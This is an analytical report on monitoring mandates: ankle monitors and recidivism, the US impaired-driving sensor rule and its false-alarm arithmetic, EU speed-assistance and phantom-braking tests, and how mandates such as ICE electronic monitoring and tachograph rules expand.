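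*Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, 2013) used this method in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. About 22 per cent of people released from prison were later rearrested, compared with 13 per cent of those who had worn a monitor, and the comparison between judges confirmed a large effect. *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (Jenny Williams and Don Weatherburn, 2022) found that non-violent offenders on monitors in New South Wales were 16 percentage points less likely to reoffend within two years than similar offenders sent to prison. Prison may have made people more likely to reoffend, or monitoring may have let them keep their jobs and families.

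The benefit of monitoring over ordinary release is much less clear. The Cook County reviewers used court data on more than 58,000 people charged with felonies between 2016 and 2018. Among those released, about 82 per cent attended every court date and about 17 per cent were arrested again, with no significant difference between people with and without monitors. The comparison was not random, and judges may have ordered monitors for the defendants they thought riskiest, which would hide some of the benefit. The parole study that the Seventh Circuit cited in *Belleau* was more favourable to monitoring.

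For someone who would otherwise be in prison, a monitor with frequent false alarms is probably still better, both for him and for the public. For a defendant whom the judge would have released anyway, the Cook County data show no benefit, while the monitor brings late-night calls, visits from deputies and, for some wearers, a return to jail over a false alert. The sheriff's programme cost the county about $28 per wearer per day.

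### A sensor in every new car

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, would extend monitoring from people with a charge or conviction to every buyer of a new car. It gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue a safety standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology". A car could comply by monitoring how the person drives to identify whether she may be impaired, by detecting whether her blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08, or by doing both. If it detects either condition, it must prevent or limit driving.

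The technology must also be *passive*, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) interprets as working without any action by the people in the car. An interlock would not qualify because the driver has to blow into it. NHTSA has worked with carmakers since 2008 on sensors that would detect alcohol in the air around the driver or through the skin of a finger. The main alternative is a camera that tracks signs of impairment such as eye movements, combined with data on how the car moves within its lane.

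NHTSA asked the public for comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. Its notice, *Advanced Impaired Driving Technology*, listed false positives among the unsolved problems, along with telling drunkenness apart from drowsiness or distraction. The November 2024 deadline passed without a rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years but requires the agency to explain the delay to Congress at least once a year. NHTSA first did so in December 2024, in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*.

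Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Hoodline's *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan* (2026) reports that on 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against a proposal by Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off money for the rule. The article lists the main objections as surveillance, false alarms, and cars that won't move in an emergency.

A month later the agency told Congress that no carmaker sold a car that could passively measure alcohol at the legal limit, and that error rates around the limit were still unacceptably high. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) estimated that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, by stopping sober drivers or failing to stop impaired ones. The agency knew of no technology that claimed to come close to that accuracy.

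The agency cites about 227 billion car trips a year in the United States, or about 622 million a day, and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year. By those figures, about one trip in 1,800 has an impaired driver, a lower base rate than in the worked example. The table assumes that every car has a sensor and that it catches 99 per cent of impaired drivers.

| False-alarm rate | Sober trips blocked per day | Sober trips blocked per year | Share of blocks that are right |
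|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 622,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 0.01% | 62,000 | 23 million | 85% |
| 0.001% | 6,200 | 2.3 million | 98% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would thus stop 227 million sober trips a year, about one for each licensed driver. That is far more than the agency's range of "millions to tens of millions", which corresponds to false-alarm rates of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. The agency does not show its calculation. The number of impaired trips is also uncertain, because it is based on what people admit in a survey. If the real number were five times higher, about 74 per cent of the trips blocked at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would be impaired ones, but the number of sober trips blocked would barely change.

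Testing for such small error rates is hard. *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera with police officers by having 36 adults drive a simulator at five alcohol levels, including zero. A study of that size can show whether a camera detects alcohol impairment at all, but even if the camera cleared all 36 people when they were sober, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need about 3,000 sober drives without a false alarm.

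### The case for the mandate

Supporters can answer that preventing deaths matters more than avoiding errors. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 per cent of all road deaths, and 11,904 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). In the 2021 act, Congress cited an IIHS estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. NHTSA values each death avoided at about $14.1 million, which would make the total benefit about $133 billion a year. Divided among the 227 million trips wrongly blocked at the worst error rate in the table, that comes to about $580 each. Before counting the price of the sensors, the benefit would outweigh the errors if a wrongly blocked trip cost a sober driver less than $580 on average.

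The harm from a false alarm would depend on how the car responds. A driver who could clear the block in a minute by blowing into a tester would lose little, but one who could not start the car at all might miss a day's work or be unable to take a child to hospital. The law leaves room for the milder response, since it lets a car "limit" driving as well as prevent it.

A second answer is that the table overstates the errors of a sensor that measures alcohol. Most sober drivers have no alcohol in their blood, and a sensor can distinguish zero from 0.08 much more easily than 0.07 from 0.08. False alarms would therefore fall mostly on people who had been drinking but were still under the limit. A higher threshold would spare many of them but would let some impaired drivers through. This argument is weaker for cameras, which could mistake a tired or ill driver for a drunk one.

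Carmakers could also have the sensor test twice before blocking anyone. If the two errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would fall to one in a million, or about 227,000 wrongly blocked trips a year. Often they would not be, since a drunk passenger's breath, for instance, would still be in the car for the second test.

Supporters can also point out that the law requires the devices to be accurate, so NHTSA cannot lawfully approve the error-prone device that critics fear. This is a good answer to the "kill switch" objection, though it also means the law has no effect until the technology improves. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects claims that the devices will arrive that year. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column opposing the mandate, reports that NHTSA had still issued no regulations in late October 2026.

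NHTSA says it remains committed to a rule but has given no date. It still has to work out what a car should do if it detects that a driver already on the road is drunk, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. Meanwhile, it is considering whether to tell buyers which new cars have impairment technology, and IIHS plans to include such features in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA has also sought approval to study a dashboard warning light for drunk drivers.

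## Warnings that drivers stop trusting: speed and attention systems in EU cars

False alarms from an ankle monitor waste officers' time. In new EU cars, false alarms go to the driver, who can ignore them and can often switch the system off. A warning that drivers have learned to ignore does nothing for safety, so the benefit depends on whether drivers trust these systems and whether the systems are reliable enough to justify that trust.

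Trust is *calibrated* when a person relies on a system as much as its reliability justifies. A driver under-trusts speed assistance if she ignores a correct warning and keeps speeding, and over-trusts it if she follows a wrong reading, such as 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 60. A driver who switches off a system that is usually wrong is doing neither.

The system can also read the speed limit too low and warn a driver who is obeying the law, which Euro NCAP says can be frustrating. When it reads the limit too high, it can fail to warn a driver who is speeding, an error Euro NCAP calls potentially dangerous.

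A larger share of the warnings that careful drivers get are false, for the same reason that base rates matter with ankle monitors. Suppose a system reads the speed limit correctly on 90 per cent of road stretches, too low on 5 per cent and too high on 5 per cent, and that a low reading always triggers a warning while a high one always prevents it. Over 1,000 stretches, a driver who speeds on half of them gets 475 true warnings and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent are true. A driver who speeds on only 50 gets about 48 true warnings and 48 false ones, so the two drivers could reasonably disagree about whether the system is any good.

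### What the systems do

*Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes when cameras, radar and sometimes laser sensors detect a likely collision. *Lane keeping* tracks the painted lines and steers the car back if it drifts across them. Manufacturers say that indicating or steering usually overrides it, according to Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026). Drowsiness and distraction systems warn the driver but do not control the car. They can monitor her directly, with a sensor such as a camera, or estimate her state indirectly. Euro NCAP's top ratings now also require the car to adjust its assistance systems to her state. For example, a car that detects that its driver is watching the road could hold back an unnecessary warning.

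*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed rules for speed assistance. Its annex, which the European Commission sent to the Council in June 2021, requires every system to determine the speed limit and show it to drivers when they exceed it. Carmakers can combine a camera with a map. The camera can detect temporary roadwork signs missing from the map, and the map can supply the limit where there is no sign.

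The carmaker also chooses how the car responds to speeding:

| Version | What the driver notices | When it starts | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then sound | A beep or a voice | Symbol within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | 5 seconds of sound |
| Flashing symbol, then pedal | The accelerator vibrates or pushes back | Symbol within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | 12 seconds of pedal feedback |
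| Pedal alone | The accelerator pushes back | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Speed control | The car reduces engine power and may brake | Within 1.5 seconds | Until she overrides it |

These versions differ greatly in strength. Suppose a driver holds 60 km/h where the limit is 50. With the version that uses sound, the symbol flashes, and after four seconds a sound starts that lasts at most five seconds. If she stays at 60 for the next ten minutes, the system need not sound again unless the limit drops. With speed control, the car slows to 50 or just below unless she presses the accelerator harder. The annex forbids carmakers from requiring drivers to floor the pedal to override it.

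The driver can switch off the whole system, or only the warning or the speed control. Because it comes back on at every start, someone who makes two trips a day would have to switch it off more than 700 times a year to avoid the beep. This is easier in some cars than in others. Heise's *Speed limit warning system becomes mandatory*, a 2024 opinion piece on a German technology site, reports that Mercedes put the button on the top level of the menu, while some other makers hid theirs deep in the infotainment system.

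### How a car can pass and still misread signs

To approve a system, a testing body drives the car about 400 km on public roads and measures how much of the distance it covered with the right limit:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

Here *d_total* is the distance driven where a sign or the national speed limit set the limit, and *d_correct* is the part of that distance on which the car had the limit right. The result, which the annex calls the "true positive distance", must be at least 90 per cent overall and at least 80 per cent on each of urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads. Each road type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the driving must be in the dark.

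Suppose a car drives 100 km, passes 20 speed-limit signs and misreads five of them, and each wrong reading lasts 1 km before the next sign corrects it. The car has the right limit for 95 of the 100 km, so it scores 95 per cent and passes the test, although it read only 75 per cent of the signs correctly. It would pass even if all five errors were in town and only 25 km of the route was urban, because it would have the right limit for 20 of those 25 km, which is exactly 80 per cent.

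The gap arises because the stretches between signs differ in length. A motorway limit may hold for 20 km, so reading that one sign correctly counts as much as reading 20 signs placed 1 km apart. The share of distance that is wrong equals the share of signs misread multiplied by the average length of a misread stretch divided by the average length of all stretches. In the example, a quarter of the signs are misread and the misread stretches are a fifth as long as the average, so 5 per cent of the distance is wrong.

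A separate test checks that the car reads individual signs within two seconds of passing them. The tester must choose at least three signs that show a number and at least three that imply a limit without stating it, such as the end of a speed restriction. The car must read them all correctly, but each sign stands alone, undamaged and uncovered, with a clear view and no bad weather. The manufacturer can supply documents for the other signs on the official list.

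Distance is a poor proxy for what makes drivers give up on the system, because they notice mistakes when the displayed limit changes, or when it fails to change as they pass a sign. It is still reasonable to measure distance, since a wrong limit that lasts for 20 km exposes people to more danger than one that lasts 50 metres.

### Thatcham's road tests

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles and rates them for insurers, published results from a road test of speed limit displays in three cars. Thatcham's team spent more than three weeks driving the cars a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. At each change in the limit, the team recorded whether the car displayed the right one. It disregarded delays of up to two seconds, the same allowance as in the EU rule,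 according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

| Car | Right by distance | Right at changes of limit | Changes it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | About 1 in 10 |

All three cars scored above the EU's overall threshold of 90 per cent of the distance driven. The MG was wrong at 25.7 per cent of speed limit changes but on only 8.7 per cent of the distance, so its average error lasted about a third of the average distance between changes. For the BMW, the ratio was about a sixth. If its errors stayed that short, it could misread about six in ten changes before it fell below the threshold. Some of these errors may have been late readings. A car that shows the right limit five seconds after the sign fails at that change but is wrong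 for almost none of the distance.

The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. The Tesla performed poorly with illuminated signs and in the countryside, where its map data was weaker. All three cars sometimes displayed 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, none of which is a legal limit in the UK. Thatcham wants carmakers to filter out such readings. This should be easy, because a car with location data can reject limits that do not exist in the country it is in.

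Thatcham tested only three cars, although it says their systems represent 10 per cent of those in new cars. It also tested them in the UK, while the annex requires the systems to work on EU roads, so the results do not show how well the systems would work in Germany or Spain. But the results confirm that the EU's measure can hide a high error rate.

A wrong speed-limit reading matters more when the car acts on it. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Thatcham's warning that an impossible limit can make a car brake or accelerate harshly if its cruise control takes its speed from the same system. The danger is like that of over-trust, except that the cruise control follows the wrong limit before the driver has decided whether to believe it. According to Brussels Signal, drivers in Belgium have described cars braking sharply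 on a motorway after reading a 70 km/h sign meant only for an exit. The outlet attributes this partly to an EU requirement for cruise control that adjusts its own speed. But speed assistance can comply with EU rules by only warning the driver, and when cruise control is on, the carmaker may choose between slowing the car and sounding an alert.

### Euro NCAP's longer test

Euro NCAP had already tested the MG and a close relative of the BMW, but its results did not reveal the problem. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP rated speed assistance as "adequate" in both the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, with which it grouped the i5. Until 2025 Euro NCAP judged these systems on a 100 km route. Since January 2026 it has driven each model at least 2,000 km in three or more countries, using its own laser, radar and camera equipment to establish the actual speed limit.

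Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) scores accuracy by distance and also by event. An event occurs whenever the legal limit or the displayed limit changes, so a system loses marks for showing a change that never happened as well as for missing a sign. An earlier version, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), required more than 80 per cent on each measure. The 2026 text prints the event requirement as "> 80 -10%", which may mean a ten-point allowance. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would fail an 80 per cent threshold but pass one of 70.

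The protocol also has weaknesses. At least 60 per cent of the driving in each country is on highways, where limits change less often, and only 5 to 10 per cent is in towns. The event score is worth two of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, so a carmaker could accept losing them. But the longer route gives Euro NCAP thousands of test points, far more than one 400 km drive.

### Cars that brake for no reason

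Unneeded automatic braking, which drivers call "phantom braking", can be more dangerous than a false warning beep because a car behind may not stop in time. In April 2025, a woman's 2020 Peugeot 208 braked fully at about 120 km/h on the A40 motorway with nothing in front of it, and another vehicle hit it from behind. After she described the crash, French drivers began to report phantom braking widely, and by the middle of that year there were more than 300 detailed accounts. These accounts do not show how common the fault is, because drivers whose systems work have nothing to report. Her car was built before the EU required automatic braking in any new model, so the law did not cause that crash, but it now requires the same kind of system in every new car.

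The French market-surveillance service for vehicles and engines has been running technical investigations since August 2025, according to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*. On its reporting form, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, the service asks drivers which systems were active, how fast they were going, whether there was a bridge nearby or a shadow on the road, and whether anyone had replaced the windscreen, a camera or a sensor. Those questions correspond to known causes. A camera can mistake a shadow or an overhead sign for an obstacle, and a garage that fits a new windscreen has to recalibrate the camera behind it. The service also asks whether the driver tried to regain control by steering or pressing a pedal, and whether she would let it examine the car.

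Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers had filed a legal complaint by July 2026, while the transport ministry was still investigating possible software and sensor faults. Germany's vehicle authority has asked manufacturers for detailed reports and may order recalls, according to Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine. Belgium's road-safety institute has also opened an inquiry.

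In one investigation, the US regulator, NHTSA, examined unexpected braking in about 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that the agency opened the case in February 2022, after reviewing owners' complaints about systems that steer and control speed together, and closed it on 29 June 2026. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records, and no crashes or injuries. The recorded incidents therefore involved at most about one car in 27. The result gives some reassurance about physical danger but less about trust, since a driver whose car has braked hard for no reason may well switch the system off.

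BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land-transport accidents, found that unneeded braking probably contributed to a crash in Paris. The driver was in full manual control when his car braked suddenly halfway along an avenue, probably because the emergency braking system reacted to nothing. He seems to have mistaken this for the ordinary slowing of an electric car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. To keep the car moving, he pressed the accelerator hard without realising it, which cancelled the emergency braking.

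BEA-TT has also recommended that France seek a change to the United Nations rule on emergency braking in light vehicles, so that drivers could no longer interrupt it. The recommendation appears in a reply to the investigators by the DGEC, the ministry's energy and climate directorate. The change would stop a confused driver from cancelling braking that she needs. But it would remove her only quick way to stop the car from braking on a clear motorway, so it makes sense only if false braking is very rare. France's investigation has not yet established how rare it is.

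### Does speed assistance save lives?

Speed assistance is meant to slow drivers down, and the European Commission argues that even a slightly lower speed helps avoid crashes or makes them less severe. A car at 60 km/h carries 44 per cent more kinetic energy than one at 50. The most often quoted estimate of the benefit is 30 per cent fewer collisions, which comes from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a group that campaigned for the law. Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations* reports this estimate and cites a Norwegian study which indicated that speed assistance is the most effective technology available for reducing road injuries.

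Both claims concern speed assistance in general, but the law allows systems ranging from five seconds of sound to a car that slows itself. A forecast for speed control does not apply to a beep, which works only if the driver hears it, believes it and slows down. The Commission's forecast of lives saved covers the whole package, so it does not isolate the effect of speed assistance. None of these figures is a count of crashes in cars with the legal minimum.

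The benefit also depends on how many drivers leave the system on. If a 30 per cent reduction required everyone to use it, and half of all drivers switched it off regardless of how they drive, the reduction would be at most 15 per cent. It would be smaller still if that half were the habitual speeders. In the example at the start of this section, though, the drivers with the best reason to distrust the system are those who rarely speed, and the benefit would shrink little if they switched it off.

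Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that inaccuracy is "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". He gave no figure, and Thatcham's experiment measured the cars rather than what drivers do. Heise's writer estimated that his Opel Corsa-e showed the right limit about 30 per cent of the time, but this is one driver's impression, and the car may predate the rules. Brake, a road-safety charity, found considerable public support for mandatory speed assistance and emergency braking but a sizeable gap between the availability of such systems and their adoption. On the French form, drivers report whether they turn off emergency braking never, sometimes, often or always. The answers will probably overstate the true rate, because they come from people who say their car has braked for no reason.

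A high switch-off rate would not by itself prove that drivers distrust the system. Someone who wants to drive at 140 km/h on a motorway may switch it off because it correctly warns her that she is speeding. More accurate cameras would not change her mind, though they might keep other drivers from switching it off after a week of false warnings.

### The campaigners' answer

Despite these failures, road-safety groups think the mandate requires too little of carmakers. A carmaker can comply with a flashing symbol and a few seconds of sound. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) urged manufacturers to go beyond that minimum. ETSC's marked-up copy of the draft rules describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable kind of system. Brake asks carmakers to design systems that do not annoy drivers.

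Accuracy should improve before intervention gets stronger, because a car that slows itself at a misread sign gives its driver a better reason to switch the system off than a car that beeps. Thatcham wants approval to depend on how accurately a system performs at each change of limit, and Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90 per cent. Of the three cars Thatcham tested, only the BMW would have passed, and only just. Pierre Cordier, a member of the French parliament, made a broader request to the government in *Dysfonctionnement des systèmes d'assistance avancée à la conduite* (2025), proposing that an independent body should be able to test any vehicle in real traffic and that a database should collect drivers' reports.

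The annex also makes the manufacturer responsible, for at least 14 years, for ensuring that the system reads speed limits as reliably as it did at approval. The manufacturer must offer map updates at least once a year, but they have to be free only for the first seven years. After that it may charge a reasonable fee, and an owner who already ignores the warnings has little reason to pay it.

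## How the scope of a mandate grows, and what has held it back

New EU cars warn speeding drivers but do not report them. Lawmakers could later require the system to slow the car or report each incident to the police, and cars already on the road would have much of the necessary equipment. Opponents of mandated devices often predict this kind of growth. Some mandates have grown far beyond their first purpose, while others have kept to their original limits for years.

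*Scope expansion* is the growth of a mandate to more people, more functions, more uses of the data, longer periods or heavier consequences. A *phase-in* is not scope expansion, because the original law already contains the later stages. For example, the EU required distraction warning systems in all new cars two years after requiring them in new models, but lawmakers had set both dates in advance. A *correction* is not scope expansion either, because it extends a rule to cases that the rule missed but its original justification covers. Corrections often bind more people too, so the test is whether the original reasons, unchanged, apply to the people added.

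EU tachograph rules show how one law can both close a gap and extend a mandate to new purposes. Limits on driving time, and the duty to record it, used to cover goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, so hauliers could escape both by using vans just under that weight. Regulation (EU) 2020/1054 extended them from 1 July 2026 to vans above 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders for hire. This was mostly a correction, because a tired van driver is dangerous for the same reason as a tired truck driver. But the regulation also doubled the period for which a driver must show records at the roadside, from the previous 28 days to 56. And it let officials use tachograph data to enforce other laws, including the rules on posted workers' pay and on how many domestic trips a foreign haulier may make. Those laws protect local firms and wages, and have little to do with fatigue.

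By the same test, requiring interlocks for first offenders as well as repeat offenders is close to a correction, since both groups have been convicted. Section 24220, which would put impairment sensors in every new car, is an expansion, because most buyers have done nothing to justify a sensor.

### Five lines of growth

Electronic monitoring has spread to more groups of people. Courts first used ankle monitors to confine offenders to their homes. *Electronic Prisons* (Pemberton, Ringler et al., 2021) describes their growing use on people on pretrial release, probation and parole. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, piloted its own monitoring programme in 2004. The people in it have civil immigration cases, and many have never been charged with a crime.

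The Vera Institute of Justice, a research group that campaigns against mass incarceration, estimates that the number of people under electronic monitoring grew nearly fivefold between 2005 and 2021. Its report, *People on Electronic Monitoring*, counts 254,700 adults in 2021, with 150,700 in the criminal system and 103,900 under ICE. A year later, ICE alone was monitoring 360,000. These totals include people who check in by phone app as well as those who wear ankle monitors.

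ICE's programme has since shrunk to about half its 2022 size. It had 183,181 people on 11 July 2026, according to TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects government immigration records. That is only about 6 per cent of the more than three million people whose cases ICE manages outside detention.

ICE's remote check-ins for immigrants have gained functions over time. Some immigrants used to check in by telephone, using voice matching. *Released into Shackles*, a note in the *California Law Review*, describes daily calls from a registered landline to confirm that the person had not absconded. In 2018 ICE introduced a phone app called SmartLINK, which uses both facial recognition and satellite location, according to TRAC's *ICE Alternatives to Detention Programs*. The number of people on the app fell from nearly 300,000 in December 2022 to just under 160,000 by March 2024,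 as TRAC's *ICE Increases Use of GPS Monitoring for Immigrants in Alternatives to Detention* (2024) reports. Over the same years the number of ICE ankle monitors rose from about 4,000 to 17,796.

The use of ankle monitors then grew much faster. *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026) gives ICE's counts of people wearing them, which rose from 20,012 in the first count of the current Trump administration to 53,192 on 11 July 2026. The programme as a whole stayed at roughly 183,000 people, so the share wearing an ankle monitor rose from about 11 per cent to 29 per cent. The programme's total headcount therefore doesn't show that ICE put tens of thousands more people on a device that tracks them continuously.

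The rise followed an internal email of 9 June 2025. In it, ICE told staff to use the monitors "whenever possible" and not to release anyone on recognisance or under supervision without some form of technology, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants*. Pregnant women were to get a wrist device. Amica Center's *Lawsuit targets new ICE rule causing widespread harm through GPS monitoring* (2026) announces a class action against the policy. The plaintiffs argue that ICE abandoned its long-standing practice of assessing each person and monitors even people it has judged neither dangerous nor likely to flee.

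The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, calls the programme the most "cost-efficient way" to make people comply with their immigration proceedings, according to Focal News' *Ankle Monitor Surge in Chicago Leaves Asylum-Seeker in Constant Fear* (2026). That claim is plausible if the alternative is detention, but much weaker for someone who was already attending her appointments without a monitor, because her alternative is the phone app or no monitoring.

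**More uses of the data.** In August 2019 ICE arrested about 680 workers at food-processing plants in Mississippi. Agents had supported their search warrant applications with location data from ankle monitors, which placed some of the wearers at the plants. ICE had fitted the monitors for a different purpose, to make sure that people turned up for their immigration cases. Hundreds of the workers arrested had never worn one.

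Local police have asked for similar data. In Massachusetts, an officer had the probation service check a man's past positions against a burglary, and in 2019 the state's highest court allowed the evidence because the man had been on probation at the time. In 2020 it threw out location data from a man awaiting trial. Police investigating a home invasion had asked whether anyone wearing a monitor had been near the house, which amounts to searching every wearer at once. The court reasoned that state law let judges set conditions to get defendants back to court, not to solve other crimes.

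**Longer periods.** ICE monitoring has no fixed term. The average enrolment was 651 days in March 2025, according to ICE, and above 700 by late August, according to TRAC (2025), which warned that ICE's data may contain errors. The average includes people who are still enrolled, whose final totals will be longer. *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring* (Daly, 2026) describes a 21-year-old mother in the San Francisco area, with no criminal record, who had worn an ankle monitor for almost two years. The longest terms are in state laws that order monitors for life.

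**Heavier consequences.** Until September 2023, a Texan who cut off an ankle monitor had violated a condition of release, and a judge or parole panel could send him back to jail. Texas law now makes it a separate felony to knowingly remove or disable the device, usually with a sentence of 180 days to two years. A defendant acquitted of the original charge can still go to prison for tampering with the monitor. The word "knowingly" should protect a wearer whose battery died, if a court believes his account.

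### Limits that lasted and limits that did not

The US never required speed limiters on trucks, although large carriers had asked for them. The American Trucking Associations, Road Safe America and others petitioned in 2006 for a 68 mph cap on vehicles above 26,000 pounds, according to the trade magazine FleetOwner. Two federal safety agencies, FMCSA and NHTSA, proposed a requirement for new vehicles in 2016. They shelved it during the first Trump administration, and FMCSA tried to revive the idea in 2022, according to CCJ's *Speed limiter mandate gets the axe* (2025). Both agencies withdrew the proposals in July 2025 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations*, Federal Register, 2025).

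The agencies dropped their speed limiter proposals for heavy trucks, citing a lack of data on safety and economic effects and uncertainty about costs and benefits, according to J. J. Keller's *DOT changes gears on proposed speed limiter mandate* (2025). Transport Topics' *FMCSA Abandons Speed Limiter Proposals for Heavy Trucks* adds that the regulators never settled on a speed. These are real gaps, but the evidence that electronic logs would save lives was also poor, and that mandate went ahead. Congress had ordered the logs, but nobody had ordered the limiters, so the agencies could drop them.

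The equipment was hardly an obstacle, since modern truck engines have a computer that can cap speed, and many fleets already use that feature. The EU, by contrast, required speed limiters on trucks above 12 tonnes in the 1990s and extended the requirement to trucks above 3.5 tonnes in the following decade.

FMCSA exempted engines older than model year 2000 from the log mandate because most of them lack the electronics that an ELD reads. Drivers with these engines keep paper logs. In 2022 the agency asked the public whether the exemption should still cover rebuilt old engines, and it has kept the exemption. The exemption matters less each year, because the newest engines it covers are now about 27 years old.

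The 2012 statute that required the logs also limited the government's use of them. The Department of Transportation may use ELD data only to enforce its safety rules for motor carriers, and must ensure that inspectors use the data only to check drivers' hours. Those limits remain in the law. But they restrict only officials, so they do not stop an employer's dispatcher from watching a truck live or a crash victim's lawyer from obtaining the logs through a court.

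EU lawmakers put stronger limits into the 2019 vehicle regulation. Drowsiness and distraction systems must delete their data immediately after processing and may not make it available to anyone else. The crash recorder may not store the part of the vehicle's identification number that would single out the car. Both limits remain in force, but distraction warning became universal in new cars only in July 2026, so there has been little time for pressure to build against the ban on keeping driver data. An investigator who plugs into a wrecked car still knows whose car it is, but the limit on the crash recorder prevents a central database of identifiable crashes.

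| Limit | Where it is written | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No required speed limiters in US trucks | Nowhere; agencies proposed a mandate | Proposals withdrawn in July 2025 |
| Pre-2000 engines exempt from electronic logs | Agency rule | Kept; covers fewer trucks each year |
| ELD data only for trucking-safety enforcement | US statute, 2012 | Unchanged; does not bind employers |
| EU driver-attention data deleted at once | EU regulation, 2019 | Unchanged; little tested |
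| EU crash recorder stores no identity | EU regulation, 2019 | Unchanged; weak at the crash scene |
| Tachograph data only for tachograph and driving-time rules | EU regulation, 2014 | Widened in 2020 |
| ICE assesses each immigrant before monitoring | Agency rules and policy | Abandoned in June 2025, according to the plaintiffs |
| ICE must publish its detention and monitoring counts | Yearly budget law | Left out in 2026 |

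A duty to publish limits an agency differently, only by letting outsiders see what it does. Kocher explains in *ICE Quietly Arresting More People Than Ever According to Latest Data* that Congress had included this duty in the annual funding law every year since 2018, but Republicans left it out in 2026. ICE apparently had no obligation to release its July figures, so the latest count of ankle monitors is public only because the agency chose to release it.

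### The slippery-slope argument

Opponents of a new mandate often concede that its first version is tolerable and object to where it will lead. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once a device is in place, the next use costs less than it would have cost from scratch.
2. The device produces data, and somebody will find another use for them.
3. Each extension is a small step from the last, so few people resist it.
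4. Therefore the mandate will grow into something that lawmakers would have rejected at the start.

In 2003, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh used street cameras to explain how one measure can lower the cost of the next. Suppose a city values a system for finding faces in a crowd at $6 million, but the system needs $5 million of cameras and $2 million of software. The city would not build it. But if the city has already bought the cameras to deter robbery, it only has to pay for the software, and it will. A voter who dislikes face searches therefore has a reason to oppose the cameras, even if she has no objection to cameras by themselves.

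The Mississippi raids fit this premise, since the location data cost ICE almost nothing extra. Truck speed limiters do not fit it, because the mandate failed even though the computers were already in the engines and switching on a cap cost little. ICE's move to ankle monitors does not fit a simple version of the premise either, because the agency replaced a cheap app with a more expensive device. Terpstra (2026), in *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, reports that the change brings significant revenue to the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. That company, GEO Group, owns BI, which runs the monitoring programme. The existing programme did lower the administrative cost. ICE already had a contractor, staff and enrolled people, so it could add more than 33,000 monitors without asking Congress for a new law.

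The premise about data holds up better. Police and immigration agents asked for ankle-monitor records because the records existed, and EU officials gained new uses for tachograph data by amending the law that had restricted its use. The premise fails when no data is kept, since an EU police force cannot demand last month's driver-attention data if the car deleted it within moments. A legislature worried about later uses therefore gets more protection from banning storage than from listing permitted purposes, because a later legislature can lengthen the list.

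The claim about small steps describes interlock laws fairly well, since they expanded in stages from covering repeat offenders to covering everyone convicted of drunk driving. But legislators took each step in public and defended it with evidence on reoffending. The sequence alone does not show that earlier steps caused later ones. That would require evidence that states with a narrow law were more likely to adopt a broad one than similar states with no law, and that the narrow law was the reason.

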